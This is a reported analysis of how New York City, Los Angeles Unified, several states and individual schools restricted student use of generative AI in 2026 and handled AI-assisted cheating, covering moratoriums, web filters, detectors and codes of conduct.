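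The city planned to publish a full "playbook" in June. According to Amsterdam News, it had not yet decided whether students could use AI for homework, or whether they could use personal chatbot accounts alongside the tools their schools had approved. In The Third Hemisphere's *Schools Don't Need an AI Plan. They Need a Teacher Support Plan*, the parent of a New York student objected that the city had ten steps for procuring AI tools but had put off the most important questions about learning.

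### The parents' campaign

Opposition to AI in the schools was already organized when the draft came out. The previous November, the Panel for Educational Policy, which oversees the school system, had rejected three contracts for curricula that included AI because its members wanted stronger safeguards. In December, Leonie Haimson, a member of the education department's AI working groups, complained to the panel that officials wouldn't tell her group which AI products were in use.

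Gould (2026) reported in *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model* that more than 1,400 parents called for a ban, citing data security, privacy and plagiarism. Kelly Clancy, a mother of three public school students, had founded Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, which wanted a two-year moratorium on all AI use in schools. Her son, a sixth grader, delivered the group's petition to the chancellor at a public meeting. Several school and community boards also passed resolutions for a moratorium, according to Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*.

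Plagiarism was among the parents' complaints, but Clancy's main argument was about development. She told Gould that there were "huge cognitive and developmental problems with offloading your thinking to AI". Some parents were angry about particular products. City Council member Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints the year before from parents whose children were talking to AI programs to learn to read.

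Samuels at first defended the draft. He agreed that families needed significant safeguards but said that "what we cannot do is allow our fear to make us paralyzed". He thought AI could help students who had fallen behind in reading, as well as English learners who needed materials at their level. Mills Rodrigo reported that he later conceded the draft had "missed the mark".

On 2 September, eight days before classes began, Samuels and Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced the moratorium. When a reporter asked how the city had moved to this policy from the March draft guidance, Mamdani said the draft was meant to begin a conversation and the new policy reflected what parents, students and educators had said since (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). The policy resembled a bill already before the state legislature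 from Assemblyman Robert Carroll, who spoke at the announcement. His bill would ban AI from most classrooms from kindergarten through eighth grade.

### What the September policy allows

New York City Public Schools states its main rule on its policy page: "Software that uses student-facing generative AI is not permitted in grades 2K–8." The city's 2-K program is for two-year-olds, so the moratorium applies from age two through the end of middle school. It lasts for the 2026–27 school year and affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of enrollment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

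High schools may use generative AI only in limited ways. Every high school student must complete two 45-minute modules a year on how AI works, its biases, data privacy and appropriate uses in school. Students in career and technical programs may use the AI tools their field requires, under a teacher's supervision. These students and those in the pilots also take a longer AI course.

The city approved five products for the pilots:

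| Product | What students do with it | Expected use |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Practice close reading and using evidence in English classes | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in math and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week, in class only |
| Brisk Teaching | Practice with texts or videos that the teacher has chosen | 20 to 40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Use AI built for a specific assignment and check its output for bias and reasoning | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments a term |
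| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop AI solutions to community problems | One class period a week for a semester |

The policy page lists these times as examples of expected use, while the NYC Mayor's Office describes some of them as maximums. The office's figures for Brisk Teaching also differ slightly, at 10 to 20 minutes once or twice a week.

The pilots are limited to 50,000 students and five classes per high school, and each student may join only one. If 600,000 students are two-thirds of the system, the remaining third is about 300,000 high school students, so the pilots can reach roughly one in six of them. Any high school can apply. Gould (2026) reported in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* that, the day before classes began, the city was still working out which schools would take part.

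Mamdani said that "none of these programs are chatbots" and that the city was not bringing in ChatGPT or Claude. Gould reported that some of the programs include chatbots that help with reading, math and grammar. Mamdani may have meant general-purpose chatbots, which will answer almost any request, but parents who took him literally would have the wrong idea of what their children might use. The policy also prohibits companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, in every grade.

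The mayor also called the pilot programs "rigorously vetted". The city's standard software review covers data privacy and security, but not yet bias or whether a product helps students learn, both of which the city has promised to add. For the pilots, officials also looked for writing and math tools "where the student does their own thinking". That criterion is sensible, but officials applied it to the products' design, and the city was still developing what it calls a limited evaluation plan to find out how the pilots work in practice.

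The moratorium has exceptions. It doesn't apply to assistive technology that a student receives through an individualized education program (IEP), the legally required plan for a child in special education, or a 504 plan, which provides accommodations for a disability. Ailish Brady, the mayor's senior adviser for education, gave the example of eye-tracking software, which lets students with severe cerebral palsy type whole papers by moving their eyes. For students learning English, she mentioned Hello!, an app that translates between students, teachers and parents.

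The draft had been less clear about disabilities. In the spring Jenn Choi, a special education consultant, told Epicenter NYC about a first grader with illegible handwriting who used a keyboard with AI-assisted word prediction. To spell "snake", he would sound out the first letter, type "s" and continue from there. Choi couldn't see how the draft applied to him. Under the September policy, he may keep the keyboard if it is part of his IEP or 504 plan. Students with disabilities and English learners also keep access to "other necessary tools", but the policy doesn't list them, so teachers will have to interpret the phrase.

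### What teachers may do

The rules for teachers barely changed. They may use approved AI tools for lesson planning and operational tasks, and the March guidance also lets them use AI, with caution, to write emails to families or analyze student data, according to Education Week (2026). They may not use it for grading, monitoring behavior, or making decisions about students, such as placement, promotion and graduation. Only qualified staff may write special education documents or provide counseling.

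A seventh-grade teacher can therefore ask a chatbot for ten discussion questions about a novel and print them out for students who may not use AI themselves. The policy deliberately sets different rules for teachers and students. Samuels defended the moratorium by arguing that children learn by struggling with hard problems, and a teacher who saves time on a worksheet doesn't take that struggle away from them.

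### The 38 programs

Many of the products schools used already included AI. Mamdani announced that the city would discontinue or disable the AI components of "more than 38" programs that did not meet its new standards. Schools may keep using a product if the company can turn off its AI; otherwise, they must stop using it.

A reporter asked whether this would affect the reading tutor Amira, products from the large reading publisher HMH, and Google's Gemini, which is built into many students' Chromebooks. Brady confirmed that the AI in Amira and in any affected HMH products would be turned off, but she didn't mention Gemini. A week later, Gould wrote that officials had not named the 38 programs, although Mamdani had said the details would be sent out.

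Samuels acknowledged that schools might have AI tools besides these, especially since companies keep adding AI to existing software. He wanted vendors to tell the city when they did so. An unnoticed automatic update could put a school that had been following the policy in violation of it.

It isn't obvious who would catch this. Asked about enforcement, Mamdani said the city trusted its teachers, principals and superintendents to comply. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, the United Federation of Teachers, objected that this could leave teachers policing software on their own. He wanted the city to "start at the source", before schools had to find out whether a product they were already using fit the policy. Mulgrew's objection is reasonable, since the central office negotiates with the vendors and classroom teachers can't inspect their code. Mamdani said the city's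 procurement system would apply the new standards to purchases, which should help more with new products than with those already in classrooms.

### AI at home and the plagiarism rule

The moratorium covers only the software schools provide. The policy page mentions homework only once, to rule out using Edia for it. The moratorium doesn't apply to a tenth grader who writes her *Gatsby* essay at home with ChatGPT on her own laptop. It doesn't apply to an eighth grader's laptop at home either, even though it covers eighth grade. This is a large gap, since nearly half of the middle schoolers in RAND's survey used AI for homework.

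At the press conference, a reporter said that students were using AI at home to cheat and asked whether teachers would get tools to spot it. Samuels replied that the city would keep supporting teachers and that conversations with parents were important. He compared the policy to the state's cell phone ban, which he said had started useful discussions about how families manage devices. Another reporter asked if students who used AI would be punished. Mamdani didn't name a penalty. He said that implementation would begin with principals, superintendents and teachers, and recalled that Turnitin had been a topic when he was in school.

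Education department officials have said that cheating with AI should carry the same consequences as plagiarism, which range from a meeting with parents to suspension. This position predates the moratorium. Gothamist reported the same range of penalties under the previous chancellor, when teachers and advocates said the policy was not widely known and was hard to enforce. "It's all very murky," said Naveed Hasan, a member of the Panel for Educational Policy, who wanted the rules written down.

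A school that treats AI cheating as plagiarism knows how severely it may punish a student, but not which uses of AI are cheating. Keir Horne, a senior at the Bronx High School of Science, told Gothamist that he fed his class notes into AI software and had it quiz him before tests. He also used AI "to check over essays" and to help figure out a math problem. Few teachers would object to the quizzes. The other two uses don't look much like copying someone else's work, but they could still defeat the purpose of an assignment, depending on what the teacher wanted students to practice.

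The guidance promised in March was supposed to cover academic honesty, and students have received mixed messages since. In April, Pate said they could get feedback from AI on their drafts. The September policy lets high school students use generative AI for "specific approved purposes" but doesn't say whether they may still ask their own chatbots for comments at home. A student could reasonably read the policy either way, and unless her teacher has given instructions, she may not learn which reading is right until someone accuses her of cheating.

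New York City Public Schools' *Discipline Code* contains the general rules on student behavior, with one set of standards for kindergarten through fifth grade and another for grades 6 through 12. The code is part of a larger conduct plan. The city held its hearing on the 2026–27 plan on 22 June, more than ten weeks before it announced the AI policy. The list of family resources on the AI policy page includes the internet use policy and the Student Bill of Rights but not the *Discipline Code*.

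Schools could explain such rules in their lessons on the Discipline Code. An earlier edition of the plan, New York City Department of Education's *Code of Conduct and District-wide Safety Plan* (2024), required them to give every student at least one such lesson, but its summary of the code mentions neither plagiarism nor AI. A short explanation of the plagiarism rule, with a few examples such as Horne's, would take little time and address the complaint that hardly anyone knows about it. The new AI modules could do the same for high school students, since they are meant to cover appropriate uses of AI in school.

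### The promise of "detection mechanisms"

Even teachers who know the rule have trouble proving that a student broke it. Michael Dowd, who teaches history at Midwood High School in Brooklyn, looks for words such as "tapestry" and "delve", which he and his colleagues associate with AI. He tried detection software but found it unreliable. Some of his students disguised copied text with software that swaps in synonyms, and handed in papers on the "Cuban Rocket Emergency" and "President Shrub". A colleague received a paper that called the Trail of Tears the "Path of Tears".

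"It's obvious," Dowd told Gothamist. "But you can't prove it." Those blunders are better evidence than most teachers get, because anyone can see that no historian uses such names. They show that software altered the text, but not whether the original came from a chatbot or a website. Better tools don't leave such traces, and according to Horne, some students who have AI write whole papers add their own errors to make them more believable.

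In September Samuels said that the department would work with schools to develop clearer "detection mechanisms" for cheating with AI. This runs against the shift away from detection that The EDU Ledger reported. Samuels didn't define the term, which could mean detection software, with its problems of false positives and humanizers. It could also mean a procedure in which a teacher compares a suspicious essay with the student's in-class writing, looks at the drafting history and asks the student to explain the argument. A common procedure of that kind would probably help teachers more than another score from detection software.

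The city's policy seems to limit how schools can use AI detectors. A detector is an AI tool, and the policy prohibits staff from using AI for decisions about students. The March draft specifically reserved discipline for human judgment. The policy doesn't mention detectors, so this is an inference, but suspending a student because of a detector's score would be hard to reconcile with it. A teacher who treated the score as one piece of evidence and made her own decision would be easier to defend.

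Privacy rules could be another obstacle. Travis Malekpour, who teaches social studies at Cardozo High School in Queens, sometimes checks papers with software from Grammarly, which the department doesn't provide. Under the March draft, staff may enter personal information only into tools that the city has reviewed and approved. A teacher could remove the student's name first, but many essays contain other personal details.

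While they waited for guidance, some teachers changed their assignments. Dowd told Gothamist that he almost never gave take-home work anymore and that students did their coursework in class, often with pen and paper. Malekpour was moving away from traditional research papers, and students in his government class interviewed people in the community. Route Fifty (2026) reported that educators at East Side, a Manhattan school, put critical thinking first, even if that meant limiting or supervising AI use.

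These changes resemble the shift that The EDU Ledger describes, but at least in Dowd's case, cheating was a large part of the reason. When he couldn't prove it, redesigning assignments was his only remaining option. But a student who writes only in class may never learn to develop an argument over two weeks, and a 45-minute period leaves little time for research. Remapping Debate argued in March that moving more homework into school would require a complete overhaul of the schedule, which the September policy doesn't attempt.

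### Objections from both sides

Many of the parents and educators who campaigned for a moratorium welcomed the policy, but some wanted it to cover high schools too. Clancy called the pilots a "gift" to the technology industry and said they outsourced teachers' work to AI without preparing anyone for the future. She was also disappointed with the screen time limits that the city announced with the moratorium. These rule out individual screen use through second grade but only recommend daily caps of 30 minutes in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. In a statement quoted by Education Week, she said the guidance "does not significantly change the material conditions of children in NYC schools".

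That description seems too strong for the AI rules, if schools carry them out. A second grader who spent part of the reading lesson talking to Amira will no longer do so. It better describes older students' lives outside school, where they can still use the same chatbots.

Supporters of AI education made the opposite complaint, that the city was withholding skills students will need after graduation. They told Gould that schools are the ideal place to learn to use AI because teachers can offer support and set limits. Julie Samuels, head of the technology industry group Tech:NYC, praised the policy's caution but recommended giving high school students more than an hour a week with AI career tools in the future.

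The argument about skills is strongest for high school students outside the pilots and career programs. Their required instruction in AI is 90 minutes a year, and many of them will keep using chatbots at home with no teacher to point out a bad answer. The argument is weaker for young children, who have years to learn and will find that the software has changed by the time they look for work. More practice with AI wouldn't necessarily reduce cheating, because a student can become very good at prompting a chatbot without knowing when she is allowed to use one.

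The moratorium lasts one year, though parents had asked for two. When a reporter asked Mamdani why he had chosen the shorter period, he said that a year would give the city time to evaluate the results, after which it could extend or amend the policy. He also said he had yet to see a study without AI company sponsorship that showed benefits for younger students.

### The review due in April 2027

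A new body, the Technology in Schools Coalition, is to assess the moratorium and the pilots during the year and report in April 2027 with recommendations for later years. Its members are to include students, educators, parent leaders, elected officials, advocates, union representatives and outside experts. Carroll, who proposed a similar ban, and Julie Samuels, who wants more access for older students, both said in September that they would serve.

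The coalition will have little evidence by April. The city had not yet chosen the pilot schools when classes began on 10 September, so the pilot will have run for about seven months at most. Schools also volunteer for the pilot, and those that apply may have more enthusiastic teachers or better equipment than the rest. If their students improve, the coalition will need to compare them with students in similar classes to tell whether AI was the reason.

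The moratorium will be harder still to evaluate because it applies to every student through eighth grade at once, leaving no comparison group in the city's schools. The coalition could compare test scores with earlier years' scores, but the screen time limits began at the same time, and students may still use AI at home.

The coalition may not address cheating at all. The policy page calls for its recommendations on "the future of technology use in NYCPS classrooms", and under the mayor's announcement it will assess the moratorium and the pilots. Neither document directs it to examine homework or academic honesty.

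## Los Angeles Unified's block on student AI access

Los Angeles Unified also restricted student access to AI in September without writing a new rule on cheating. Its moratorium covers every grade, including high school. Administrators introduced it with filtering software, without a school board vote. The board members on the district's AI committee found out at a public meeting.

### The rule before September

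Under the earlier rule, students could use approved generative AI tools if they were at least 13, had completed lessons in digital citizenship (responsible behavior online) and had reviewed the district's responsible use policy, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive. They also needed a teacher's direction. Under the responsible use policy, students were to cite their sources properly and not give approved chatbots personal information. The policy did not cover chatbots they used outside the district's network.

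The district was once keen on AI. It relaxed its 2022 ban on ChatGPT, and in March 2024 it launched its own AI-assisted learning platform, Ed. By the spring of 2026 it was moving away from classroom screens, under pressure from a group of parents and teachers called Schools Beyond Screens. Sandra Martinez Roe, a member with a child in fourth grade, told Education Week (2026) that AI was "not properly vetted" and that the district should spend the money on nurses, therapists and teaching assistants.

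In June the board voted unanimously to limit screen time. Students get no devices until second grade, and the time allowed increases as they get older. The resolution set no limits on AI, but it created a committee of three of the seven board members to draft an AI policy, which the full board could vote on in 2027.

### The announcement on 2 September

The day before the committee first met, Dale's *How will LAUSD students use AI?* still described the age-13 rule as current policy. Anya Meksin, deputy director of Schools Beyond Screens, told Dale that the district should discard the rule and "start from scratch".

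At the meeting, the district's chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, and its head of technology said that students could no longer use generative AI on district devices. The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, had thought the district was "still operating under last year's policy", according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026). Parents who had come to demand a moratorium had to change their speeches. One of them, Bridie Lee, thanked the staff and said "perhaps our work here is done".

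Blume reports that senior administrators had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the June vote on screen time. That is a loose reading of the vote, since a limit on screen time doesn't settle which software students may use, and the board had just given the AI question to a committee. Nick Melvoin, another committee member, did not object to the block, but he noted that it "didn't really come from the board" and said he was "of two minds". Gonez largely agreed with limiting access, though she didn't expect the pause to last forever.

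Melvoin also wanted the district to publicize the decision, since many parents in the room clearly hadn't heard of it. A filter works even if no one announces it, but students have to know what a rule about cheating prohibits before they can follow it.

### Who lost access

The moratorium applies to an estimated 378,000 students for the 2026–27 school year, but far fewer of them had been allowed to use the blocked tools. Students under 13 were already excluded, and the youngest no longer had devices. The change therefore mainly affects students from about eighth grade up.

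The Los Angeles block includes high school students, unlike New York's moratorium, which stops at eighth grade and allows older students some supervised use. A Los Angeles high school student who took the lessons and used an approved chatbot in class last year can't use it this year. Her teacher still can, because the restriction doesn't apply to staff.

New York also exempted assistive technology for students with disabilities. Neither Blume nor Dale mentions a similar exemption in Los Angeles. A special education plan is legally binding, so the district would presumably have to keep any AI tool that a student's plan requires. It is less clear whether a student learning English could keep using a translation app that no plan mentions.

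### How the filter works

The district uses Lightspeed, a web filter that stops Chromebooks from opening any website or app categorized as an AI tool. In *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, Dale reports that David Cooper, the senior director of information technology, said tablets have a comparable tool.

Filters of this kind check each site or app against a list sorted by category. This works well for ChatGPT, which has its own address and is plainly an AI tool. It works less well for a new chatbot that nobody has categorized yet, or for an AI feature inside a product in another category. A district that blocked every product with an AI feature would lose much of the software its schools rely on.

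The filter also works on a student's own laptop if she signs in to her district profile. Douglas Le, the interim chief information officer, told the committee that the district can also track AI use in its accounts on personal devices. But a student can sign out or use her phone. In Education Week's November article *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026), an educator said that nearly all his students already had Gemini on their smartphones. Common Sense Media found that most students who run into a block switch to a personal device, which suggests that many in Los Angeles will do the same.

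Lightspeed also records how long students use each app, "to the second", as Le put it. The district plans to show this information to families, teachers and the board. Le presented it as a way to measure screen time. These records would be weaker evidence of cheating than a drafting history, since they show how long a student had an app open but not what the student wrote.

### AI inside ordinary software

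Some of the AI students encounter at school is built into software they use for other reasons. Klein lists design features in Canva and PowerPoint, translation apps, programs that read text aloud, and the summaries at the top of Google's search results. Predictive text, which suggests the next word of a message, now sometimes uses generative AI too.

In 2025, a high school English teacher in Los Angeles Unified noticed that students who had struggled all semester were suddenly getting A's on his tests (Jones, 2025, *A Google tool exposes weaknesses in schools’ AI policy*). He suspected cheating but couldn't work out how they did it until a student showed him Google Lens. Google had recently made this visual search tool easier to use in its Chrome browser, where students could open it from a toolbar icon. A filter that blocks only chatbot websites would not have stopped them. A test on a laptop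 needs tighter controls, such as the exam software that Texas Law uses, or the teacher can give the test on paper.

Search summaries are harder to avoid because they appear without students asking for them. About three-quarters of American teens and tweens use or interact with them, according to a Common Sense Media report. Los Angeles directed students not to interact with the summaries. This is another discursive measure, in Corbin and colleagues' term, and even a willing student can't fully comply because, as Klein points out, students can't "unsee" an answer at the top of the page. Ordinary websites they click through to may also contain AI-written text, perhaps without a label.

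Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor who studies AI, told Klein that districts announcing a ban probably mean only that they are turning off chatbots and other tools that will write an essay or solve a math problem for a student. He expected "weird, unexpected edge cases" in which someone learns that a familiar product contains generative AI and asks whether it is still allowed.

Supporters of the bans don't think these difficulties are a reason to give up. Kelly Clancy, who led the parents' campaign in New York, called it "a lazy argument" to say that AI isn't worth banning because it is in everything. She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, also believes districts can turn off the most problematic parts of educational software, but she would prefer that schools or communities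 decide, because families in a district as large as Los Angeles want different things.

Clancy and Lee are partly talking about different bans. Los Angeles Unified can block the best-known chatbots on its Chromebooks, which removes the easiest way to cheat during class, but it can't keep generative AI out of everything students read and use. Removing individual AI features depends on the companies that make the software.

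### Google's change to Search

In early November, Google announced that from January, K-12 students will be able to use its search engine only if their district accepts the version with AI features. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, said schools that want AI off "have the choice to not have Search on at all", according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools*.

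Schools can still turn off Gemini, a separate product. Search will keep the summaries, called AI Overviews, and AI Mode, which answers questions directly. Google says its Guided Learning feature will be the default and will take students through problems step by step instead of giving them quick answers to schoolwork. Google presented the change as a response to educators who asked for more control. Lila Byock, the founder of Schools Beyond Screens, called it "bullying".

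Guided Learning may well be better for students than a finished answer, but it is still generative AI. If Los Angeles accepts it in January, students will have generative AI on district devices halfway through a school year in which the district promised to block it. If the district refuses, students will lose a search engine they use for research and assignments. The district could switch to another search engine, but it would need one whose AI features it can turn off.

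The district said it was reviewing Google's announcement (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?*). By 1 December, district leaders and policymakers elsewhere were increasingly objecting to the change (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*).

### What counts as cheating

District officials announced no change to the rules on cheating when they disclosed the moratorium. Sadaqatmal said there was not yet a policy on what students could do on devices the district doesn't own. Dale found no rule preventing students from using AI on personal devices to complete schoolwork.

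As in New York, the moratorium doesn't settle whether a student may ask ChatGPT at home for an outline of her *Gatsby* essay. If neither her school nor her teacher has addressed this, the closest districtwide rule is the instruction to cite sources properly. That doesn't help much, because she could credit the chatbot and still skip the thinking her teacher wanted her to practice.

The moratorium may leave students less sure of how they should use AI. Under the earlier rule, a teacher who wanted a class to use AI had to direct students to an approved tool, which was a natural time to explain what it was for and where to stop. Students also had to take the digital citizenship lessons first. Now that students can't use AI in class, teachers have less reason to discuss it, but students can use it for homework without any instructions.

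The moratorium also has a different purpose from the district's 2022 ban, which officials justified as protecting academic honesty. The moratorium grew out of a campaign against screens, and Sadaqatmal said the district wanted to keep "teaching and learning at the center" of its decisions. That fits The EDU Ledger's claim that concern has moved from catching students to protecting learning. But the district responded by restricting access, and the reports of the September meeting describe no changes to assignments or exams.

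### The committee's review

The committee is to send the board its recommendations by the end of the 2026–27 school year. Gonez wants a policy that protects students' health and development but also prepares them for the world after graduation. Tanya Ortiz Franklin, the third member, said she looked forward to helpful uses of AI, though her example, a tool to help parents understand the district's budget, was not for students.

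In October, LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found education experts and students divided over the restrictions. The district then announced a survey of parents, students and staff to help it decide how schools should use AI (Yu, *LAUSD wants to hear from parents*, mid-November 2026). By early December, the district had not announced any recommendations or changes to the moratorium.

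The federal government is unlikely to decide for the district. In August the US Department of Education cautioned schools against treating educational technology like consumer technology, but said limits on devices were ultimately a local decision. Local politics may make the moratorium hard to undo. Mills Rodrigo expects organized opposition if either Los Angeles or New York loosens its restrictions again.

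The committee scheduled meetings for 21 October, 9 December, 20 January, 3 March and 7 April. Google's change takes effect in January, so the district will probably have to decide whether students may use an AI search engine months before the committee finishes its work.

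## States, districts and single schools that write their own cheating rules

Neither New York City nor Los Angeles has specified which uses of AI count as cheating on homework. A state or a single school could do so instead. Most states have published advice on AI but left this decision to their districts, and many districts have left it to teachers.

### State guidance

In a review published in early September 2026, Chalkbeat found that at least 37 states and the District of Columbia had issued guidance on AI in schools, ranging from short web pages to a 400-page document in Illinois. Academic integrity often got no more than a page or a few paragraphs, while AI literacy and time-saving uses for teachers got more space. At least 13 states had also passed laws on AI in education, but most direct agencies and districts to write guidance. New York State had published nothing for educators,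 so New York City's teachers had no state guidance to consult.

More than a third of the states warn schools not to rely solely on AI detectors, and half of the ten largest school districts discourage using them. These warnings are sensible because detectors often miss disguised AI text. But many states offer teachers little beyond an acceptable use policy. California adds a list of questions for districts to consider when they write their own integrity rules.

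*What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance* (Boser and Hensley, 2026) names Utah as one of the states with clearer guidance. Under Utah's model wording, students may not copy from generative AI without approval and documentation, or submit AI-generated work as their own. Teachers must make clear when students may use AI, and schools handle violations through their existing procedures. The wording covers a student who hands in a chatbot's essay on *Gatsby*. It is less helpful when a student takes an outline from the chatbot and writes every sentence herself, because her teacher still has to decide whether an outline counts as "work".

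Utah also wants teachers to redesign assignments to require "personal context, original arguments, or original data collection". Delaware's guidance contains the same phrase, so the two states probably drew on a common template. Original data may be the best protection of the three, because a teacher can ask to see completed survey questionnaires, while a chatbot can invent a childhood memory in seconds.

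North Carolina suggests that students share links to their AI chats so teachers can see how they used the tool. Boser and Hensley object that this would give teachers much more student work to review. A student could also share one conversation and leave out another.

Boser and Hensley want states to require districts to define and prohibit cheating with AI. Justin Reich, a professor at MIT, gave Chalkbeat a reason for caution when he said "there's no evidence-based policy" and "we're just making stuff up." The lack of evidence is a good reason not to promise that a particular rule will reduce cheating, but a weaker reason to leave cheating undefined. Whether a student may get an outline from a chatbot depends on what the assignment is meant to teach, and a district can decide that without waiting for a study.

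### Florida's binding rule

Florida went beyond guidance on 16 September 2026, when its Board of Education voted to make school districts and charter schools add AI requirements to their internet safety policies, according to WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026). The board also passed rules for the state colleges, according to Goñi-Lessan's *State board approves artificial intelligence guidelines for K-12 Schools, colleges* (2026). In August, WLRN's *Florida looks to require each state college to implement AI policies* (2026) had reported a proposal for each of those colleges to adopt its own policies.

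The state universities have a separate governing board, so this vote did not cover them. But *DeSantis administration moving to regulate AI from pre-K to Ph.D* (Waagmeester, 2026) described the state's education bodies as working together.

The Florida Department of Education's rule, *Internet Safety Policy*, gives districts until 1 July 2027 to adopt their policies, so students may see no change this school year. One of its fifteen minimum requirements concerns academic integrity. Districts must address plagiarism, permissible classroom use of AI, and how to verify that students wrote their own work. Where appropriate, they must also let students show what they have learned through drafts, reflections on their use of AI, and work done without it.

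Florida has therefore put part of the shift toward redesigned assessment into a state rule. Districts must still decide what counts as cheating and how to punish it. The rule's definitions also leave two gaps.

The integrity requirement applies to "AI instructional tools", which the rule defines as generative AI software that a school or other educational body makes available to students. ChatGPT on a student's own account doesn't fit that definition, so the requirement, read literally, doesn't cover the most common problem. A district can write a broader policy, though, and it would be odd to verify authorship only when students had used the school's software.

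The definition also excludes AI used for detecting or classifying, so the rule's accuracy and transparency standards for teaching tools don't seem to apply to AI detectors. A district could buy a detector to meet the verification requirement, and the rule contains no warning against relying on it.

Under other, stricter provisions, a student may use an AI tool directly only if a parent opts in, and the school must offer a comparable alternative without AI. Tools must also keep records of student interactions for at least 30 days, mainly so that parents can see them. These records might help a teacher check a suspicious essay, but they would cover only the school's own tools, and 30 days may be too short for a long research paper.

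### The vote in Manassas City

Sara Brescia, a school board member in Manassas City, Virginia, thought it would be easy to add AI to the student code of conduct. On 14 July 2026 she proposed extending two traditional prohibitions to it, according to Potomac Local's *No ChatGPT Ban* (2026). Unauthorized generative AI would count as forbidden assistance on independent assignments, and presenting AI-generated work as original would count as plagiarism. Students would need a teacher's permission to use AI and would have to cite it. Chalkbeat reported that penalties for breaking any of these rules went as far as expulsion.

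Under such a rule, the *Gatsby* student would have known that she needed her teacher's permission to ask ChatGPT for ideas, an outline or smoother wording.

Two weeks later the board considered two versions of the code. One didn't mention AI, and the other included detailed language on "misuse of AI or other digital tools". Brescia moved to adopt the detailed version. The vice chair, Zella Jones, offered the other version as a substitute, and it passed 6–1.

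The main objection was that teachers could not reliably prove a violation. Diana Brown warned that the policy could set teachers up for failure and lead them to misjudge students. Lisa Stevens mentioned detection software with an error rate of about 50%, much worse than the leading tools in recent tests. She also asked whether staff had been trained to identify AI use, and the superintendent, Kevin Newman, replied that there had been no specific districtwide course. Dayna-Marie Miles feared that accusations without clear verification could allow discrimination.

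Brescia called detection software a "red herring". She argued that teachers had always caught plagiarists by noticing that two essays were alike or that the work didn't match a student's known ability. The comparison only partly holds, because a chatbot's essay usually doesn't match another essay, and unexpectedly good work might just mean that the student tried harder.

Still, the difficulty of proving AI use doesn't justify leaving it out of the code. Jones herself said that the existing rules already treated unauthorized AI use as cheating. If so, teachers in Manassas have to prove it whether or not the code mentions AI, and the board's vote only made the rule harder for students to find.

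The objection is stronger against the penalties. A teacher who wrongly makes a student rewrite an essay does much less damage than a district that wrongly expels one. The requirement to cite AI would also have created a new offense, since a student with permission to use AI could still get into trouble for forgetting to cite it.

The vote left the district's code of conduct without a definition of improper AI use, even though a 2024 regulation on generative AI directs staff to identify "improper uses as defined in the MCPS code of conduct". Brescia found it "bizarre" to adopt a code without that definition.

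The board was close to a compromise. Miles preferred Prince William County's shorter wording, "unauthorized use of artificial intelligence", and Brescia said she could support something like it. But Jones was uncomfortable writing a third version on the spot. Several members thought they might return to it on 11 August, though the code had to be printed before students came back. The chair, Jill Spall, stood by her vote but would have liked the code to mention AI. Brescia told Chalkbeat that the student code of conduct has nothing on it.

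Falls Church, another small city in northern Virginia, took the opposite approach. In June its school board gave initial approval to an AI policy with consequences for misuse in the code of conduct, according to The Falls Church Independent's *F.C.C. School Board Hones New AI Policies Toward 'Human Judgment'*. Under the policy, decisions on grading and discipline must rest substantially on human judgment. This addresses some of the worry in Manassas, because a school could hardly discipline a student on a detector's score alone.

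In nearby Fairfax County, the argument was about who should write the details. FFXnow (2026) reported in March that the superintendent's revised proposal dropped the section on procedures and left her to develop guidelines. Board member Melanie Meren circulated an alternative that put specific guidelines in the policy itself. Staff can update guidelines faster than a board can amend a policy, but families have little information about the rules until staff write them.

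### East Side Community School

By spring 2025, staff at East Side Community School in Manhattan were holding several meetings a week with students they suspected of using AI inappropriately. The city had given schools no formal guidance. Assistant principal Joe Vincente decided the school needed its own policy, according to Route Fifty's *NYC’s Education Dept. is releasing a long-awaited AI policy*, which Chalkbeat first published.

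Vincente formed a staff committee and gathered suggestions from students and parents. The school hired substitute teachers so the committee could work undisturbed in the library, and he put in many hours of his own time. They produced a 12-page draft that set out acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI and how the school should respond to violations. Its central rule is "we prohibit the unsupervised use of generative AI for all schoolwork and assessments."

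This avoids the question of how much help is too much. The *Gatsby* student is not allowed to brainstorm with ChatGPT alone at home, even if she writes the whole essay herself, but she might be allowed to do so in class with a teacher watching. The city's September policy has since narrowed that option by letting high schools use generative AI with students only in limited ways.

Vincente's reason was that students who use AI on their own will, "more often than not", learn less. He also thought they could pick up AI later if they left school with strong reading and writing skills. He isn't against the technology, and took part in a fellowship on Playlab, one of the products the city later approved for its high school pilots.

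East Side students can graduate by completing portfolios instead of taking New York's Regents exams. This gives the school fewer chances to see what students can do under supervision, so it has more reason to worry about whether they did the portfolio work themselves.

The ban still depends on students' cooperation, and a teacher who suspects a violation has as much trouble proving it as a teacher in Manassas. But students who want to comply can easily tell what is allowed. The rule may also simplify conversations about suspected cheating, since a student who admits to using a chatbot at home can't argue that she used it only for ideas.

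Few schools have put in this much work. Others that took a comprehensive approach often relied on one employee with the expertise and motivation to lead it. At Sunset Park High School and John Bowne High School, teachers who had attended training sponsored by the American Federation of Teachers helped start faculty committees. Many schools had no formal discussion. One Brooklyn English teacher, who said "I feel that I do not have backup," told Chalkbeat anonymously that she would love clear rules.

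### Labels at Brooklyn Collaborative

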